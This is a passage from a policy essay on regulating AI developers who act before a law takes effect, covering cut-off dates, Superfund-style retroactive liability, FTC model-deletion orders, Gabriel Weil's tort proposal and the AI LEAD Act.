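Courts keep the exception narrow, since almost any agency could say that notice invites evasion. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington struck down a rule that barred most asylum claims from people who had passed through another country on their way to the southern border. The government argued that advance notice would set off a surge of arrivals, but its main evidence was a newspaper article. An agency that wants to regulate AI without notice would need stronger evidence, such as filing records from an earlier deadline. A court might accept evidence like Virginia's generator applications, most of which arrived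 in the last two weeks before the deadline.

Legislators can rarely take people by surprise, because they debate in public. But a bill's sponsor can write a past cut-off date into the first draft. This discourages a rush only if people think the bill will pass with that date still in it.

### What a cut-off date for AI would need

A cut-off date in AI can work only if officials can prove when something happened, connect it to what they regulate, and refuse to forgive those who acted late. The soy traders could do the first two because satellites photograph fields every year and each field stays in the same place.

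Data-center applications come closest to this. The agency date-stamps each one on arrival, and the site doesn't move. If Virginia's stricter generator standards had covered every application filed after February 17, 2026, when the House of Delegates passed its version of the bill, Google would have gained nothing by filing on June 30. A cut-off date can't override a vested right, though, and the agency would still have to reject placeholder applications, which a developer could file by the dozen whenever it suspected a bill was coming.

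It is much harder to establish when a developer obtained its training data, because the date on a computer file is easy to change. A developer could prove that it had a file by a certain day by depositing a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents, with a regulator. This would work because it is extremely difficult to make a different file that produces the same code. But developers would need time to make their deposits, and they could go on copying in the meantime. Fenwick needs a month to copy forty million pages, so it could copy about ten million during a one-week grace period. Legislators could avoid this by accepting only evidence that already existed on the cut-off date, such as storage bills from an outside company, and by requiring whoever claims the exemption to supply it.

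Even a perfect record of the files would not show which of them went into a model, so officials would also need the training records. They would then have to decide what counts as the same model. If Fenwick trains a new model in 2028 on the output of its exempt one, the new model benefits from the old pages without containing a copy of them. Brazilian farmers did something similar when they sold soy from a banned field through a neighbor's farm. A simpler rule would exempt particular finished models, identified by hashes of their weights, and treat any retrained version as new. That would catch the 2028 model, but it would also give Fenwick a reason to keep selling an outdated one.

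Published weights are easy to date, since thousands of people may download them on the first day. But nobody can recall them, so a cut-off date can affect only businesses that obey the law, for example by barring cloud companies from hosting models that were published after that date and have not been safety-tested. A developer that hoped to earn money from hosting would then gain nothing by publishing early, but one that wanted attention or influence still would. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act does not remove even the financial incentive, because legislators set its August 2025 date a year ahead, which gave developers a reason to publish before then.

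Refusing to forgive late entrants may be the hardest part, because AI models are replaced quickly. NMFS could defend a seven-year-old control date because whiting boats last for decades. If Fenwick's legislature took two years to pass the licensing bill, nearly every model on sale would be newer than March 3, and every developer would want the date moved. Legislators would then face pressure from the whole industry and its customers, as New York's council did from Uber's riders. A cut-off date in AI therefore has to come shortly before the rule, or people will expect legislators to abandon it.

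It may also help if legislators decide in advance that a late developer can keep its model if it pays more than it saved by ignoring the date. With the original numbers, Fenwick would expect to lose by copying early if it were certain to be charged more than 60. The owners of the pages would get paid and customers would keep the product they rely on, so legislators would find it easier to stick to the charge than to an order to scrap the model.

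## Liability and model deletion for past conduct

If a charge is set in advance, Fenwick knows what early copying will cost. A legislature or court can also wait until Fenwick has copied the pages and then make it pay. The payment may compensate the owners, but it can't undo the copying, and no matter how large it is, it deters Fenwick only if Fenwick expects it beforehand.

A new law can make people liable for something that was legal when they did it. When a court interprets an existing law, it only decides what people already owed, so the defendants in the lawsuits over training data could at least have guessed at the risk. Superfund, the best-known American attempt to make companies pay for past conduct, relied on a new law.

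### Superfund's bill for old waste

In 1953 Hooker Chemical sold a filled-in canal in Niagara Falls, New York, to the local school board for one dollar. The company had buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste there. The city grew over the site, known as Love Canal, and in 1978 the state began moving families out because chemicals were seeping into their basements. In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund, to clean up such sites and make the companies responsible pay for the work.

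According to EPA's *Superfund Liability*, companies may have to pay for acts that predate the law. Liability is strict, so following industry standards is no defense. It is also "joint and several," which means that if nobody can separate the harm each company did, the government can collect the whole cost from any one of them. EPA explains that the government only needs to show that the site contained waste of the type a company sent there, and doesn't have to trace that company's particular waste.

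Suppose a landfill costs $30 million to clean up. Three companies sent waste there: Ashby sent half, Birch 30% and Cole 20%. Cole has since gone bankrupt. The government can demand the full $30 million from Ashby. Ashby can then sue Birch, and the court will divide the cost by whatever factors it considers fair, such as how much waste each company sent, how toxic it was and how carefully each handled it. If the court considers only volume and splits Cole's $6 million share in the same proportion, Ashby pays $18.75 million and Birch $11.25 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, a trust fund covers the cleanup when the government can't find anyone who is responsible and able to pay.

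In 2024 the EPA added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the Superfund list of hazardous substances. Testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2025) confirms that the same retroactive, strict and shared liability applies to them. A company could therefore owe money for chemicals it released decades before the listing. But a company that released them in 1995, after fifteen years of Superfund cases, had some reason to expect this, while Hooker had very little in 1953.

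### What Superfund changed

Superfund could influence only companies' later conduct, and only if they expected to pay for it; it could not change how carefully they had buried waste in 1953. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) tests for this effect in toxic spills, using differences in when states adopted their own versions of Superfund and in the liability rules they chose. It finds that strict liability made spills less serious, but only when the analysis allows for the possibility that a state's pollution problems influenced its choice of law. Because the result depends so much on the method, it deserves moderate confidence at best.

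*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) also found signs that companies responded to strict liability by moving risky production to smaller firms. These firms have less to lose because, as the paper points out, a firm can't pay out more than its assets. Large companies may therefore have seemed more cautious partly because they had moved the danger to someone else. Both the safer handling and the transfer were responses to liability for waste that companies had not yet spilled.

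Superfund's legal costs have more to do with its retroactive reach. In 1992 Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the research organization RAND found that 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims went to lawyers and other transaction costs rather than cleanup, compared with 21% for large industrial companies. Insurers had written many of the policies decades earlier, without anticipating Superfund, and went to court over whether those policies covered Superfund liability. With future waste, they could have priced the risk or refused to insure it. The Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Status Quo*, which argued against the law, said cleanups also took longer because companies tried to shift liability to one another. That is plausible when one company can end up with the whole bill, but these delays come from shared liability and would occur with new waste too.

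Superfund also made old industrial land harder to sell, because buyers could become liable for waste that previous owners had buried. In 2010 the economist Hilary Sigman compared American cities and found that where states imposed joint and several liability, industrial land in central cities was cheaper and more of it stood vacant. A lower price compensates the buyer for the risk, but the vacancies suggest that the discount wasn't always enough. The study compared ways of sharing liability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making liability retroactive, though buyers of such land worry mainly about waste that is already there. In 2002 Congress protected new buyers who investigate a site before purchase and take reasonable steps to contain what they find.

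Retroactive liability raised money from companies that had profited from cheap waste disposal, but it also led to extensive litigation and left land idle. It spared taxpayers part of the bill, which is a good reason for the policy but has nothing to do with deterrence.

### How far back American law can reach

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from punishing someone for an act that was not a crime at the time. If Congress made unlicensed copying a crime in 2027, prosecutors could not charge Fenwick for copying in 2026. Since 1798, however, the Supreme Court has applied this ban only to criminal punishment, so lawmakers have much more freedom to make people pay for past conduct.

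*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) concerned a factory worker whose colleague had sexually harassed her. The harassment was already illegal, but the law did not allow her to recover damages. Congress changed that while her appeal was pending, and she asked the Supreme Court to apply the change. The Court refused, because it presumes that a law does not attach new consequences to past acts unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 1996 a federal judge in Alabama relied on *Landgraf* to hold that Superfund did not cover waste dumped before 1980. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year.

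*United States v. Carlton* (1994) shows how far Congress can go in changing the law for past conduct when it states its intent clearly. In October 1986 Congress created a tax deduction for estates that sold shares to employee stock plans, but forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, an executor, noticed. That December he bought shares for an estate and sold them to such a plan two days later, saving the estate about $2.5 million in tax. A year later Congress closed the loophole retroactively to October 1986. Carlton had followed the law exactly as written, but the Supreme Court upheld the change, noting that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little more than a year.

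In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 law as it applied to Eastern, a company that had moved out of coal mining in 1965. The law required Eastern to help pay for retired miners' health care, which could have cost it as much as $100 million. The five justices in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. Four thought it took Eastern's property, and the fifth thought it denied Eastern due process. This split makes the ruling hard to apply to other laws, and courts have continued to uphold Superfund.

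A law that clearly charged AI developers for copying done in the previous year or two would resemble the law in *Carlton* more than the one in *Eastern Enterprises*. But *Carlton* involved a tax, not damages, so developers could contest the comparison.

The European Union took the opposite approach to old pollution. Its Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 does not apply to damage from events before April 30, 2007, the deadline for member states to put it into effect. This spared companies any surprise, but it also gave them three years in which they knew they would not be liable under the directive for damage they caused, though they could still be liable under national laws.

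### Why companies discount a later penalty

Occidental Petroleum, which had bought Hooker in 1968, agreed in 1995 to pay the federal government $129 million for Love Canal. If Hooker had known this when it sold the canal in 1953, it could have covered the payment by investing about $7.5 million at 7% a year. The managers who made the sale had even less reason to care, because another company's shareholders would be the ones paying, 42 years later.

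The delays in AI are shorter. Anthropic settled about four years after its first large downloads. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a payment due in four years is still worth 76% of its face value today, but if a startup's investors want a return of 50% a year, it is worth only 20%.

A company can also limit how much it can lose. In an earlier example, Fenwick had a one-in-four chance of paying a fine of 240, so its expected penalty was 60. If Fenwick pays out its profits and keeps only 20 in the company, the fine can cost it no more than 20, and the expected penalty falls to 5. A large company, by contrast, may earn so much from acting early that no likely award would deter it. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was small compared with the company's later value.

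Companies may also hope that the government will relent. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, barred an AI writing service called Rytr from offering a tool for generating reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move, FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order for Burdening AI Innovation* reports that the commission canceled the order a year later. Two commissioners had dissented from the original order, and one of them had since become chair. The case was about fake reviews rather than training data, but another company facing an order could reasonably conclude that waiting for the next administration is worthwhile.

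The usual objection to charging for past conduct is that it is unfair to people who obeyed the law at the time and can't go back and act differently. The best reply is that a foreseeable rule doesn't take them by surprise. Fenwick read the licensing bill and hurried because of it, so it can hardly complain if the final law charges for copying done after the bill appeared.

The reply works for Fenwick but is easy to abuse. A law looks more foreseeable after it passes than it did before, and Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. A company that treated every bill as a future law could do almost nothing. It is fairer to hold companies liable only for what they did after a specific proposal became public, which would exempt Fenwick's earlier copying. Companies that hid what they knew about a danger have a weaker claim to this protection, because they helped delay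 the rule.

### Orders to destroy a model

A fine leaves a company with the model it built. Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the model as well. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the practice through a series of settlements and orders, including these four:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data for political advertising | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
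| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data used without consent, and models trained on users' biometric data |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission | Improperly collected data, and models built with it |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Images from the system, and algorithms developed from them |

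All four companies faced complaints under laws that already existed when they acted. The remedy was new, though, much like the damages in *Landgraf*. Everalbum could have known that misleading its users was wrong, but when it trained its models, the FTC had probably never ordered anyone to destroy a model.

The orders relied heavily on the companies' own statements that they had complied. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and 90 days to delete the face data and the models, and required sworn statements that it had done so. The company also had to file a compliance report after a year, keep records for ten years and answer the FTC's requests for information within ten days. FTC staff could interview employees or pose as customers. The order lasts at least 20 years. It did not require an outside expert to inspect the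 company's computers. Lying in the sworn statements would have been perjury, which is a serious threat to an executive who has to sign them, but a company could easily hide a copy of a model.

It is hard to say how much value these companies lost. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, and the FTC dealt with its trustee. The order also bound the company's successors, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new model that did not use the app users' data. It paid no money, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, but JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* reports no indication of which algorithms, if any, they would have to delete. Rite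 Aid also had to tell other companies to delete what they had received, according to the FTC.

The FTC kept requiring model deletion through January 2025, in cases against the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo and several sellers of personal data. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible. In 2023, however, the FTC let Amazon keep voice models trained on children's recordings that the company should have deleted, and only barred it from using such recordings for new or improved models.

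The FTC has since become less enthusiastic about deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Law360's *US FTC Could Be Headed Away From Data Deletion Remedies* reports that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem." PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that there was no fine because the FTC can't impose one for this type of first offense.

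Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the company certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models. Clarifai had received the photos twelve years earlier. Face recognition improved so much in that time that models from the early years were probably worth very little, and Clarifai had already used them.

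### When the unlawful data is a tiny share

The FTC's standard wording covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it was reasonable in the early cases, because those models were fairly specialized and seem to have owed much of their value to the disputed data. The rule is a poor fit for large general models. Wilf-Townsend estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare are about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using Shakespeare had been illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, including its ability to write software and translate German.

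The threat of deletion gives a single owner great bargaining power. Suppose one website supplied 1,000 of Fenwick's 40 million pages, and the model is worth 100 units. By page count, the site contributed 0.0025 units. If its owner can credibly threaten to have the model destroyed, Fenwick might pay thousands of times that amount to settle. The owner of a second website could then make the same threat.

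Wilf-Townsend still sees a place for deletion, because a company that pays a fine can keep using a harmful model, and regulators can order deletion without working out how much the model was worth. He proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, compare the harm to each side and to the public, and look for less drastic remedies. Judges already weigh most of these factors when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The Copyright Act lets them order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies but doesn't require it. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under that law.

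The FTC's own power to order model deletion is less clear. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a statute the FTC had long used to recover money from wrongdoers did not authorize it to do so. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, highlights Wilf-Townsend's argument that the ruling does not bar model deletion, because deletion controls future behavior rather than taking past profits. But no court had decided the question when he wrote, because companies had accepted deletion in settlements instead of fighting it.

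A developer could instead try to remove the disputed data's influence from a finished model. This is difficult because the model may have learned the same fact from many lawful pages, and nobody can easily prove that the data's influence is gone. For a large model, the Amazon approach of keeping the data out of the next version often makes more sense, since the old version will soon be outdated. But the order would also have to cover the old model's output, because otherwise the developer could train the new model on it.

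### Gabriel Weil's proposal

AI could cause harm so large that no company could pay the damages, or that nobody would be left to collect them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, to make developers pay for that risk in smaller cases, before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, he argues that current American law is inadequate because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

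Weil would first apply strict liability to the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which the law already applies that standard.

Punitive damages would then cover the risk of catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, but the developer will never pay it. If the accident happens, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. A one-in-ten chance of paying that $100 million costs the developer $10 million on average, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise have ignored.

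The arithmetic depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the punitive damages should be $1 billion. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so the larger award would be hard to defend without a change in the law.

Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes higher punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but a judge would have to know which accidents those are.

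Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. This disagreement matters less than it seems during the gray period, because even as a gap-filler, liability gives developers who expect to pay for harm a reason to be careful before detailed rules exist.

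Insolvency is a bigger problem for the proposal. A startup that can't pay $10 million won't worry about another $100 million, and Alberini and Austin's findings suggest that large developers might leave the riskiest work to such startups. To address this, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's proposal to require liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer would charge for the risk before release, when the developer can still change its plans.

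Courts could adopt strict liability without legislation, and their rulings usually apply to earlier conduct. If a court decided in 2028 that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, the decision could cover an accident in 2026. Developers who have read Weil can anticipate such a ruling, but few would think it very likely, so a statute passed in advance would deter them more.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue the makers of AI systems that harm them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* presents it as a way to stop companies from putting speed to market ahead of safety. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about its product, and strictly liable if the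 product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. This is narrower than Weil's proposal, which would not require a victim to prove a defect.

Under the bill, if a developer can't pay, the business that uses its system may have to pay instead, as Birch and Ashby had to cover Cole's share of the landfill costs. Businesses would then have a reason to avoid developers with little money or insurance.

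The bill's last section would apply the law to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier, which is the clear statement *Landgraf* requires. This would remove the advantage of releasing a risky product before the law passes. But it would also cover products released years before anyone proposed the bill, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns of due process and fairness concerns. Congress could avoid most of the surprise, while keeping most of the deterrent, by covering only conduct after September 29, 2025, the day the senators introduced the bill.

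The competing RISE Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would protect some developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. It would cover only conduct from December 1, 2025 onward, so a developer could not use it to escape liability for an earlier mistake.

In June 2026 the AI LEAD Act was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A developer that gave it a 5% chance of passing would count a $100 million award under it as an expected cost of $5 million at most. Existing law may worry developers more. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.
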